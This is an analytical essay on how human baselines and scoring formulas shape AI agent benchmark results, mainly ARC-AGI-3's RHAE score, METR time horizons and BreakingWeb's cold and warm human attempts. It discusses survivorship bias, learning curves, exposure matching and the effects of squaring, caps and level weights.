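In the game su15, fewer people set the baselines for later levels. At least ten of the 13 players completed the first level, eight the third, six the fourth and only three the fifth. Those three finished all nine levels. The first baseline therefore represents most players, while each of the last five is the median of three people who were probably unusually good at this game. Later levels also carry more weight, so the baselines drawn from the fewest people affect the score most.

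In bp35, the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of the two finishers. If the other 12 players would all have needed more actions than this player, the "median" is the second-best of 14. With the spread in our example, this player would need about 55 actions on a level that would take the typical player 100. In r11l, where everyone finished, the same rule selects the sixth-best of ten, who needs about 106. An agent that takes 106 actions would score 100% in r11l but about 27% in bp35, although its performance relative to the whole group is the same.

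This kind of error is called survivorship bias. It lowers the baseline only if the people who finish use fewer actions than the others would have needed, which is plausible for puzzles but not guaranteed. A patient player may finish by trying everything, which takes many actions, while a more efficient player gets bored and leaves. In TUINAUT-BENCH, the two participants who completed the most tasks pressed more keys than average.

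Time limits can also remove people who understand the game but play slowly. Six players completed level 8 of bp35, but four of them never completed level 9. A player who reached level 9 after 28 minutes had only two minutes left before the cut-off. The baseline for a late level can therefore depend on how quickly people played the earlier ones.

Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a player has taken 150 actions on a level when time runs out, we know that they needed more than 150, but not how many more. Leaving the player out throws away this information. Recording 150 would also be wrong, because it would treat an unfinished attempt as finished.

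Failing a level counts against agents but not people. According to Han and colleagues' account of the official scoring, an agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete, and its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The human baseline excludes people who fail that level.

Applying the agents' scoring rule to people shows how much this matters. The ten players of ka59 completed 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 of its seven levels. Even if they had played every completed level perfectly, they would average only 44% on the game. The same calculation gives an average of 67% across the five public games with exactly ten plays. These are upper limits, since real players also lose points for inefficiency.

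An agent that scores 50% on ka59 has therefore done better than the average participant, even though its score looks like half of human performance. The zero-score rule doesn't affect an agent that completes every level, but that agent still has to match baselines that leave out the people who struggled most.

### A player who never existed

Taking the median separately for each level creates another oddity. In this invented game, three people each get stuck on a different level.

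| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 20 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Second player | 20 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Third player | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Median for each level | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The medians describe a composite player who never gets stuck and finishes in 60 actions, half as many as any real player needed. An agent that gets stuck on one level, as all three people did, would have an efficiency ratio of 0.25 on that level.

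The effect is usually much smaller than this. If a game has seven levels with the spread in our earlier example, and people's results on one level don't predict their results on the next, the sum of the level medians is about 10% below the typical total. If the same people are fast or slow on every level, the two are equal. The composite can even be slower than everyone in the group if each person has one exceptionally good level instead of one bad one.

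The composite player also changes over the course of a game. On the first level of su15 it resembles a typical participant, and on the last level it resembles a typical participant among those who finished. It never fails a level, because every level has a baseline. To score 100%, an agent must therefore complete every level in the benchmark, which no participant did, since each saw only about nine games.

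A similar problem affected the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where the "100%" for humans meant that at least two people had at least partly solved each task. The forum post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* notes that no individual is known to have scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems. The human figure describes a panel's combined results, in which other people's successes make up for one person's failures.

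Level medians are still useful for finding where an agent wastes actions. For a claim about a whole game, it would be better to add up each person's actions and then take the median of the totals. That would compare the agent with a performance somebody actually gave, but it would include only the people who finished.

### Counting the people who failed

The easiest improvement is to report how many people completed the game alongside the efficiency result, as in "The agent used 20% fewer actions than the median completer, and 2 of 14 people completed the game." This requires no extra data, because anyone who has calculated the baseline already knows how many people finished. Readers can then see when a median comes from a small and possibly exceptional group, although this doesn't correct the baseline.

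Another option is to take the median over all attempts and rank every failure below every success. If seven of ten people finish, the upper median is the sixth-best result, which is an action count. If only five finish, the sixth-best result is a failure and the baseline is undefined. This would happen on the last level of 19 of the 25 public games. An undefined baseline is awkward for a leaderboard, but it correctly shows that the typical participant didn't finish.

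A benchmark could use a lower rank, such as the number of actions within which a quarter of all participants had finished, so that the baseline would be defined more often. Only four of the 25 games (bp35, g50t, sp80 and su15) would lack a baseline for the last level. This standard is stricter than the median, but it represents the same position in the whole group in every game.

**Survival analysis** uses the partial information from people who stopped. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients leave before the end, and it works for actions as well as time. Suppose ten people reach a level. Five complete it, after 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions. The others stop after 35, 50, 70, 100 and 120.

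The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, goes through these events in order. Each time someone finishes, it multiplies the estimated share of people who still need more actions by the fraction of remaining players who did not finish at that point.

| Actions | Still playing beforehand | What happens | Estimated share who need more actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | One finishes | 90% |
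| 30 | 9 | One finishes | 80% |
| 35 | 8 | One stops | 80% |
| 40 | 7 | One finishes | 69% |
| 50 | 6 | One stops | 69% |
| 60 | 5 | One finishes | 55% |
| 70 | 4 | One stops | 55% |
| 80 | 3 | One finishes | 37% |

The player who stops after 35 actions counts as still playing until then and leaves the calculation afterward. The share of players who have not finished first falls below half at 80 actions, so the estimated median is 80. Using the median among completers, which is 40, would make the baseline twice as strict.

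The estimate of 80 assumes that the people who stopped would have done about as well as those who carried on. This is reasonable if they stopped because the session ended, but too optimistic if they stopped because they were stuck, in which case the true median is probably higher than 80. No finite number of actions is correct for people who would never have solved the level.

ARC Prize has published replays of all 342 plays in the public games, including the failures, so other researchers could try this. The late levels would still be difficult to analyze, because the replays can't show how many actions people would have needed on levels they never reached. Analyzing each player's total actions over the whole game would at least include everyone from the start.

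### How METR treats failed human runs

METR faced the same choice in its work on time horizons. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Like ARC-AGI-3, METR bases the human time for a task only on people who succeeded. On the longer tasks in the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

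Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because they would have needed far more attempts to work out how the chance of success rises with time on each task. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. Their payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The payment scheme in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions may have had the same effect.

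This argument is only partly convincing, because models also abandon tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classified 16 as premature abandonment. These runs count as failures for the agent, while a person's abandoned attempt is excluded from the baseline. They acknowledge that using only successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter and so underestimates the models. They expect the bias to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

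They also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, using the method they applied to models. The result was about 1.5 hours, although people paid to spend up to eight hours on a task should have had a horizon of about eight. OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, would already have been ahead of them. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives to give up made the human figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues instead for comparing models with people's actual success rates. Neither figure is a good estimate of human ability, because the 1.5 hours measures what those contractors did under that payment scheme and the eight hours is an assumption about what they could have done.

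METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also adjusts for failure. It divides the human times for OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, by the human success rate of 72.36%, which increases each time by about 38%. The result is the expected total time for someone who keeps trying until they succeed, if every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success.

The same correction would multiply the action count for bp35 by seven, because one player in seven finished. But repeated attempts aren't independent when a person is missing an idea, so the correction makes more sense for occasional slips than for puzzles that some people can't solve. A second attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game also wouldn't be a first-run attempt. METR didn't apply the correction to its own tasks, again because it thought many of the human failures weren't relevant to models.

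In METR's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, most task lengths are still the geometric mean of successful human times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If nobody provides a usable time, METR relies on an expert's estimate or on times from its own quality checks. This lets METR keep very hard tasks, but with less reliable human figures. ARC Prize instead revises or drops a game that fewer than two people can finish.

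Most of the longest tasks now rely on these substitutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the task's true length, while 80% of times from a single successful attempt are within a factor of three. METR also expects most of the longest recorded lengths to be too high, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be those with the largest overestimates. Leaving out failed attempts makes recorded lengths too low for the tasks that people did try, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

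## How do practice and earlier exposure change the count?

A person's action count on the same task can vary greatly depending on what they have done before. Someone who programs the office heating panel for the first time learns during the task. Once they have found the weekday schedule for Monday, they don't have to search for it again for Tuesday. If they clear the settings and repeat the job, they also benefit from having done it before. If they then use another manufacturer's panel, some of what they know transfers, such as the habit of looking for the schedule under a settings icon.

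A first-run count is supposed to include the actions people take while learning the task. Practice on the same task or experience with similar ones lowers the count because some of that learning has already happened, so a baseline means little unless we know how much of each the participants had.

### Learning curves

Psychologists have two standard formulas for improvement through repetition, which Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, compare. With attempts numbered from N = 1, they can be written as

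power law: T = A + B × N^(−r)

exponential law: T = A + B × e^(−r(N − 1))

where T is the time an attempt takes, A is the level a person approaches after long practice, B is the excess on the first attempt and r is the rate of learning. Under the exponential law, every attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining excess. Under the power law, that fraction shrinks as practice continues.

Suppose these laws also held for actions, and a newcomer to the heating panel started at 40 actions and approached the optimal 12 with practice. Both laws can give 26 actions on the second attempt (with r = 1 for the power law and r = 0.69 for the exponential), but their predictions differ from the third attempt onward.

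| Attempt | Power law | Exponential law | Average of a fast and a slow exponential learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 19 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) examined 15 data sets, from motor skills to problem solving, and the power law fitted better in all of them. But they had averaged each data set across participants. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted individuals separately in 17 data sets, the exponential law did better for most of them.

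The last column of the table shows how averaging can mislead. The fast learner loses 80% of the remaining excess with each attempt and the slow learner loses 20%, so both follow the exponential law exactly. But their average stays close to the power law for several attempts, because the fast learner soon has little excess left to lose.

Evans and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a third curve, the delayed exponential, usually fit best. In this curve, improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. One of their examples is alphabet arithmetic, in which people check sums such as F + 9 = O. They count through the letters at first, and at some point begin to remember the answer instead. Puzzle games could plausibly produce the same pattern, with a player's action count hardly changing until they see the rule.

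Researchers fitted these curves mainly to response times, so their fit to action counts needs to be tested separately. People can get faster by hesitating less while making just as many clicks. When Yin and colleagues had people repeat tasks on unmodified websites, the median time fell by 57% but the median number of browser events fell by only 28%, so a curve fitted to the times would have badly overstated the drop in actions.

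Two attempts also aren't enough to tell which law is right, since either can fit any two falling values. A proper test would have each person repeat a task perhaps ten times and fit a separate curve to each person's results. Until such a test is run, a GOMS prediction is a reasonable guess at the flat end of the curve, but we have little basis for predicting the steep part.

### What the gap to the optimal path measures

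*ARC-AGI-3* tracks a best first-run playthrough as well as the optimal path and the human baseline. This playthrough combines the lowest first-run action count on each level, so the counts can come from different people. The paper estimates exploration as the gap between this playthrough and the optimal path, assuming that the best newcomer wastes very few actions.

Luck can make this gap far too small. For example, a level might have four identical switches, one of which opens the exit. The optimal path takes 10 actions, and each wrong switch adds four more. Newcomers have to guess, so they need 16 actions on average. But among ten newcomers, there is a 94% chance that at least one tries the right switch first and finishes in 10. The best first-run count then equals the optimal one, and the method yields an exploration count of zero, although most newcomers had to explore.

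The gap can also be too large, since it includes mistakes by people who already understand the game. Liu and colleagues count failed plans and slips of the hand separately from false beliefs about the rules.

Some learning requires no actions. In 57 of 1,425 cases, participants in that study recognized a mechanism before it operated. For example, one person identified a green endpoint as the goal and headed for it. People also compared the games with things they already knew in 37 of the 144 recordings. One person mistook an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. The gap therefore measures, at best, the exploration people still needed after their prior knowledge had helped them.

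Not all of the gap between the optimal path and the human median is necessary exploration. The *Schema* system, using the model Fable 5, completed all 25 public games with 57% of the human baseline's actions. Much of what the typical person did was avoidable, at least for a player with that system's abilities and knowledge. It is uncertain how much of that knowledge was specific to these games, because they were already public.

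### A first run on the ninth game

Each ARC-AGI-3 participant had a single attempt at each game, so a "first run" excludes practice on that game but can still reflect what the participant learned from other games. By the ninth game of a session, a participant knows that the first level is an easy introduction and that later levels combine rules from earlier ones. They may also have learned to test each control before doing anything else.

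ARC Prize's statement that people and AI received identical information is therefore true of the instructions, but not of experience with the format.

ARC Prize limits transfer by requiring each game to be new. As a practical test, its developers ask whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program, a joint program of 100 lines would be a warning sign, but one of 120 lines would pass, even though it saves 80 lines by reusing what the games share. The test also can't detect shared conventions, such as the easy first level, that help a person explore but don't appear in a finished solution.

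We don't know how much transfer there was between games. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't report how the games were ordered or whether action counts fell over a session. Tiredness after an hour of puzzles could also have pushed the counts back up. The order matters most if some games usually came late, because the baselines for those games would then come from more experienced players.

### Cold and warm attempts in BreakingWeb

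BreakingWeb measures repetition directly. Yin and colleagues built 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, including email, shopping and a patient portal. Each task has a clean version and an intervention version, in which the instruction stays the same but something on the site goes wrong. For example, the site may display "Saved" without saving anything, or search results may contain near-identical decoy products. A competent user can notice and work around every intervention.

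For the human study, the researchers chose 140 tasks, four for each combination of website and difficulty level. Four annotators did most of the work. They didn't test websites they had designed, and different people did the clean and intervention versions of each task, so nobody could learn a task in one version before doing the other. In each version, the annotator made a cold attempt with only the instruction, then a warm attempt straight after the site was reset, whether or not the first attempt had succeeded.

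| Website | Attempt | Tasks passed | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cold | 76.4% | 75.7 s | 37 |
| Clean | Warm | 80.7% | 32.3 s | 26.5 |
| Intervention | Cold | 66.4% | 82.0 s | 47 |
| Intervention | Warm | 75.0% | 39.7 s | 32 |

The interventions lowered the human pass rate by 10.0 percentage points on cold attempts and by 5.7 on warm ones. The six main agents' pass rates fell by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points on the full set of tasks, which Yin and colleagues describe as three to five times the drop for warm humans. But cold attempts are the closer match, because the agents started every run with a new conversation and no memory of earlier ones. The agents' drop was about 1.8 to 2.8 times the human drop on cold attempts.

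Yin and colleagues suggest that people improved most in recovery strategy on the second attempt, because their pass rate rose by 8.6 points with interventions and by 4.3 without. A simpler explanation is that the second attempt contained exactly the same intervention, so someone who had been fooled by a false "Saved" message knew where to expect it. Repeating the task with a different intervention would show whether people had become better at recovering in general.

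Yin and colleagues use cold attempts to estimate whether people can solve a task at first sight, and warm attempts to estimate how many steps an efficient person needs. Warm attempts suit the step estimate because the person has already found the right pages and buttons, so fewer of the recorded steps come from searching. They divide the agent's steps by the person's warm steps, which is the inverse of the efficiency ratio used here.

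The raw events in the table include individual key presses, so the recordings need cleaning first. As in ComponentBench, the cleaning merges consecutive typing in a field. It also combines scrolls less than 0.4 seconds apart and drops mouse movements that have no effect, but it keeps retries, failed clicks and checks that a change was saved. The result shows what a person did when repeating a task they had just done, and Yin and colleagues don't present it as the optimal path.

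This choice makes the standard considerably stricter. If cleaning shortened cold and warm recordings equally, an agent that matched the typical cold attempt would have an efficiency ratio of about 0.72 against the warm one on a clean site, and about 0.68 with interventions. Readers could mistake the low ratio for wasted effort by the agent, when it would mainly reflect the person's earlier practice.

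Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the cold attempts are "not literally cold", because annotators may use the real websites in their own lives. The four main annotators also each recorded 70 task-version combinations, so they had plenty of time to get used to the copies.

The count depended about as much on the annotator as on whether the recording was warm or cold. A second group of annotators repeated 35 of the combinations, and their warm event counts typically differed from the originals by a factor of 1.58. By comparison, the median cold count was 1.4 to 1.5 times the median warm count. In six cases, the second annotator found a shorter valid path. ComponentBench's annotators agreed much more closely, presumably because tasks of two or three steps leave little room for choice.

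Practice made the annotators' success rates more alike. On clean sites, the rates ranged from 60% to 89% on cold attempts and from 74% to 86% on warm ones. A warm baseline may therefore depend less on which annotator did the task, at least for success.

### What the agent brings to the task

An agent's exposure is easier to control than a person's, because its developers can delete its notes. But within a single game, an agent may have a far better memory than any participant. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied an agent that writes scripts and notes as it plays. The harness logs every action and screen, and the agent can search this log repeatedly without using a counted action, whereas a person who forgets what a control does may have to use another action to press it again.

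Carrying knowledge forward can also increase the count. An early version of this agent completed the first level of one game by assuming it could push boxes, then failed the second by relying on the same assumption. Wu and colleagues found that the most damaging errors came from beliefs that were true on one level and false on the next, such as a number the agent had written into a script. The agent starts each game afresh because it can't open the files from any other game, whereas a person playing their ninth game still remembers the first eight.

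*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested how much such memory helps by giving agents 200 grid puzzles of 25 types. New puzzles of each type appeared throughout the run, and agents were penalized for wrong answers and for using worked examples. A control version of each agent had its memory erased before every puzzle. Afterwards, both versions attempted new puzzles of the familiar types and puzzles of unfamiliar types.

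| What the agent kept | Cost saved on familiar types | Cost saved on unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| Notes (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 12% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert guidance on what to save (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 74% | 7% |
| Weights trained to imitate the larger model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57% | 29% |

The 12% and 7% savings were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Notes helped when an agent met the same type of puzzle again and had good guidance on what to write down, but only training produced a clear benefit on new types. These are small models on static puzzles, and the savings aren't measured in actions. Still, the results suggest that for a benchmark of unfamiliar games, deleting an agent's notes between games matters less than knowing what its developers trained it on.

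The extreme case of exposure is a program that already has the answers, such as one ARC Prize released that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It doesn't need to understand the games, because the same actions always produce the same result. *ARC-AGI-3* calls tuning a system to known games "task-specific overfitting", and the official leaderboard excludes all public-game scores because nobody can verify that a developer avoided it. One competition entrant also found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the score on the hidden ones (ARC Prize, 2026).

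Private games prevent an agent from memorizing solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of generated games that resemble them. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with the earlier ARC benchmarks, intentionally or not. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped.

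General knowledge gives agents a head start too. Liu and colleagues found outside analogies in 26 of 119 successful agent runs, which is similar to the share for people. One agent compared a game to peg solitaire and another to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. The agents recognized 7% to 11% of mechanisms before those mechanisms first operated, compared with 4% for people. The human figure may be too low because people don't say everything they notice.

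### Matching exposure

A benchmark can give a person and a language model the same test conditions, but not the same earlier experience. Which conditions it should match depends on the claim the results are meant to support.

| Claim about efficiency | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| On first contact | A first attempt at a new task | A first attempt with no notes, on a private task |
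| After one rehearsal | A warm attempt | A second attempt, with notes from the first |
| After similar tasks | A first attempt late in a session | A first attempt after the same earlier tasks, with its notes |
| In routine use | The task as part of a regular job | The task with a manual or relevant training |

BreakingWeb's published comparison sets the agent in the first row against the person in the second. Separate baselines for first attempts (cold) and repeat attempts (warm) would fix this mismatch, and the recordings needed for them already exist. The agent's first run could then be compared with the cold count, and a second run with saved notes with the warm count. ComponentBench can't support these comparisons because it keeps the shorter of two passes, so some of its reference paths come from first attempts and others from repeats.

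Warm attempts would be more informative if the task's details changed, because they would then test whether people learned how to do the task rather than whether they remember where they clicked. Continual-ARC generates a new puzzle each time a puzzle type returns. BreakingWeb can also regenerate its tasks with different content, so a third attempt on a new version would be a natural addition.

When a session has several tasks, researchers usually randomize the order to deal with practice effects. Suppose each game a person plays lowers their count on the next by 3%. In a session of nine games, a game that always came last would have a baseline about 22% lower than if it had always come first. With a random order, every game's baseline would be about 11% too low for a complete beginner. Games could then be compared fairly with each other, but the baselines would still be too strict for an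 agent that has never played one.

With only ten players per game, most of them could also happen to play a particular game late in the session. It would be safer to plan the order so that every game appears about equally often in each position. Researchers could then check whether action counts fall over a session, and either correct for the decline or let the agent play the same number of practice games.

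Training is the hardest kind of exposure to match, because a developer can't remove it before a test the way they can delete notes. The best available protection is to write new tasks after the model's training has ended and keep them private. Even then, an agent trained on similar games is more like an experienced player of the genre than a newcomer, so its efficiency ratio against newcomers may partly reflect that experience.

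## How does the scoring formula change the result?

The formula that combines results across a game's levels can determine whether an agent looks better or worse than a person, even when the human baseline is fixed.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent | Human ÷ agent (h/a) | Agent ÷ human (a/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 0.5 | 2 |

Two correct calculations give opposite impressions of the agent's efficiency. The average of h/a (human actions divided by agent actions) is 1.17, so the agent seems 17% more efficient than a person. But the average of a/h is also 1.17, so the agent seems to need 17% more actions.

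### Why the averages contradict each other

The ratio h/a, human actions divided by agent actions, is 1 when the agent matches the human. It rises to 2 when the agent uses half as many actions but falls only to 0.5 when it uses twice as many, so the good result on level 1 outweighs the bad one on level 3. With a/h, the bad result outweighs the good one.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, described this problem in computer benchmarks. Engineers divided each machine's running times by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. With a different reference machine, the same running times could produce a different winner. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for such ratios, because it gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference.

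For three levels, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratios. Here it is 1 for both h/a and a/h, because a ratio of 2 on one level cancels a ratio of 1/2 on another.

This summary doesn't suit every purpose. The agent saved 5 actions on level 1 but took 60 extra on level 3, and the two don't cancel out for someone who has to wait for every action. In total, the agent took 145 actions against 90, or 61% more.

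| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of h/a | 1.17 | What is the average efficiency ratio, if every level counts equally? |
| Mean of a/h | 1.17 | How many times the human count does the agent take on an average level? |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | By what factor do the counts typically differ? |
| Total actions | 61% more | How much more does the agent have to do to finish the whole game? |
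| Levels at or below the human count | 2 of 3 | How often is the agent at least as efficient as the baseline? |

The total is a mean of a/h, weighted by the number of human actions in each level. Level 3 accounts for two thirds of the human actions, so it gets two thirds of the weight.

The choice of formula also affects results in real data. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on an agent for ARC-AGI-3, measured how the human baselines changed when ARC Prize republished 15 games in April 2026. The total over those games rose by 11.3%, but the average change per game was 15.8%, because several of the shorter games had large increases.

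A practical reason to average h/a, despite its bias, is that it can handle failed levels. If a failure counts as infinitely many actions, h/a is zero and the average stays finite, whereas a/h and its average are infinite. The geometric mean of h/a is zero if the agent fails even one level. The Weighted Efficiency Score used with OSWorld-Human and the ARC-AGI-3 score both average a form of h/a.

### Building the ARC-AGI-3 score

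The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), has five steps.

1. Divide the human baseline for each completed level by the agent's count and square the result. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.
2. Cap the level score at 1.15.
3. Average the level scores within the game, with the level number as the weight, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.
4. Cap the game score at the weighted share of levels completed.
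5. Average the game scores, with every game counting equally.

The first four steps can be written as

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

game score = min(C, Σ(level number × level score)) ÷ W

where C is the sum of the level numbers the agent completed and W is the sum of all the level numbers in the game.

In the example, the squared ratios are 4, 1 and 0.25. The cap reduces the first to 1.15. The game score is then

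(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 6 = 65%

The agent completed every level, so the cap in step 4 is 100% and has no effect. If it scored 35% on a second game, its overall score would be 50%.

Following the example through the steps shows how much each one does.

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of h/a | 117% |
| Squared | 175% |
| Squared and capped | 80% |
| Squared, capped and weighted | 65% |

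Squaring alone raises this agent's score, because it turns a ratio of 2 into 4. It lowers the score only when the cap removes most of that gain.

ARC Prize added the square and the weights to the formula on 9 March 2026 and raised the level cap from 100% to 115% on 14 April, according to its toolkit changelog. With the same baselines, our agent would have scored 83% under an unweighted average of plain ratios capped at 100%, 62.5% after the March change, and 65% after the April change.

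### Two versions of the cap

The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* is slightly different. It applies the cap to the ratio before squaring:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The highest possible level score is then 1.15², or 1.32, and our agent gets 68% instead of 65%. But the text of the same paper gives the range of level scores as 0% to 115%, and the documentation also sets the maximum at 1.15.

The printed equation is probably a mistake, because the software seems to follow the text. The changelog for the published toolkit describes a cap on the level score, not on the ratio. Han and colleagues, who used the official scorer, print the formula with the square inside the cap. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 agent, gives the same formula and identifies it as the one used for the official scorecards.

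To reach the maximum score under the printed equation, an agent must use 13% fewer actions than the human baseline. Under the official rule it needs only 7% fewer, because a ratio of 1.07 squared is about 1.15. The paper and the documentation both use the phrase "1.15x human baseline", which is easy to misread as the 13% requirement.

### Does squaring help?

Under a plain ratio, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which *ARC-AGI-3* argues is too high for such an inefficient run. Squaring the ratio reduces the score to 25% and is meant to separate near-human agents more clearly from inefficient ones.

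Critics reply that there is no good reason to square the efficiency ratio of agents that are less efficient than people, and that the resulting score is informative only for agents close to the human baseline. They are largely right. A score of 50% accurately describes an agent that is half as efficient as a person, but squaring lowers it to 25%, which readers will naturally take to mean a less efficient agent.

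The claim about separating agents holds only for ratios above about 0.5. Squaring spreads those agents out and squeezes together the ones below. Raising the ratio by 0.1 always adds 10 points on a plain scale. After squaring, going from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 19 points, but going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 3. The formula is least sensitive near zero, so it suits today's stronger systems better than the leading models at ARC-AGI-3's launch, which scored under 1%.

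Squaring can't change which of two agents scores higher on a single level, but it can change which has the higher average score across two equally weighted levels.

| | Level 1 ratio | Level 2 ratio | Mean ratio | Mean squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Uneven agent | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The uneven agent takes 20 times as many actions as a person on level 2 and still wins comfortably after squaring. This is an odd result for a benchmark whose documentation says that the score should reflect consistent performance. (ARC Prize's own runs would stop this agent before it finished level 2, but it would still win, with 0.405.)

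Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. If a baseline is 20% too low, the squared score is 36% too low. In the April revision, the total baseline for the game sc25 rose from 216 to 350 actions. If the baseline rose by the same proportion on every level and no cap applied, the score of an agent with unchanged action counts would have risen by a factor of about 2.6 on that game, compared with 1.6 under a plain ratio. This magnification matters in practice because the baselines for late levels sometimes come from only two or three people.

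I think the case for squaring the ratio is weak. A plain ratio is easier to interpret, less sensitive to noise in the baseline and more informative about weak agents.

### What the cap prevents and what it hides

The case for a cap is much stronger. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of an agent that finds a 2-action exploit in a level with a baseline of 20 actions. The ratio is 10, so without a cap the squared score would be 10,000%. Even if this were the first of five levels, with a weight of one fifteenth, it would add 667 percentage points to the game's score.

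*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case. Its benchmark asks agents to draw a path across a grid under hidden rules and scores them with the RHAE formula. The human reference is the mean number of actions taken by team members who solved the level without having seen the rules. *Witness* scores the same runs with the caps, without them, and with the optimal path in place of the human count. These are the results for the first five levels of 17 private games.

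| Model | With caps | Without caps | Against the optimal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 36.4% | 156.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 5 | 30.6% | 210.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8% | 224.1% | 19.5% |

Each model leads in one column, though the lead in the last column is too small to mean much. The uncapped scores are a misleading measure of overall performance because each model finished fewer than five of a game's 20 levels on average, and a few very short solutions must have produced most of the 224%. Averages of human-normalized Atari scores can have the same problem. Over all 20 levels, GPT-6 Astra Pro leads under all three formulas, so the ranking doesn't always depend on the formula.

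The cap also prevents the benchmark from measuring performance beyond the human level, which is the main objection to it. *Schema*, running Fable 5, used 57% as many actions as the human baseline and scored 99.2%. An agent that used 57% of the baseline on every level would score 308% uncapped, but its capped score would be 100%, the same as that of an agent that equals the baseline.

Two runs in *OPINE-World* show the same loss of information. Both completed three levels of the game g50t with a score of 24.6%, but one took 88 actions per level and the other 117. Han and colleagues report total actions next to RHAE so readers can distinguish such runs. This is better than removing the cap, which prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the score.

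### What a score of 100% allows

Because the cap on a level's score is now above 100%, high scores on some levels can make up for a low score on another. How low that score can be depends on where the level comes in the game.

Suppose an agent reaches the cap on four levels of a five-level game. The table shows the most actions it can take on the remaining level and still score 100%.

| Weak level | Most actions allowed, as a multiple of the baseline |
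|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 |

An agent can now score 100% on a game while taking 20% more actions than the baseline on the hardest level, or several times as many on an easy one. ARC Prize states that a score of 100% means an AI beat every level at least as efficiently as the median human, which was true when the cap was 100% but no longer is.

A system can beat the baseline on total actions and still miss the maximum score. With Fable 5, *Schema* completed each of the 25 public games in fewer total actions than the baseline but received the maximum score in only 19. In the other six, it presumably took too many actions on one or more levels, and its savings on other levels counted only up to the cap.

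### Weights and completed levels

RHAE puts all levels on the same scale before it applies any weights. *ARC-AGI-3* explains this with the game vc33, whose sixth level takes about ten times as many actions as its first. If the score used total actions, a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would add more actions than all of level 1 takes. The weights restore part of this difference by counting level 6 six times as much as level 1.

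The paper justifies the weights by saying that early levels are meant to be easy and that an agent may sometimes finish one by luck. Its tests support the point about luck for the first level of ls20, which a player pressing random keys has a 1 in 355 chance of completing. Levels were usually accepted only if that chance was no more than 1 in 10,000.

Luck therefore justifies a low weight for level 1, but not a steady increase from level 2 onward. The paper justifies the increase by arguing that later levels require a fuller understanding of the game. That is a reasonable judgment about what to reward, but the data don't show that level 6 reveals exactly twice as much about a player's understanding as level 3.

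In our example, the weights lower the score from 80% to 65% because the agent did worst on the last level. With the same three ratios in reverse order, it would score 95%, though its average ratio would be unchanged. It would take 20, 20 and 30 actions on the three levels, or 70 in total, compared with the human's 90. The higher score is reasonable here because the agent saves the most actions on the longest level.

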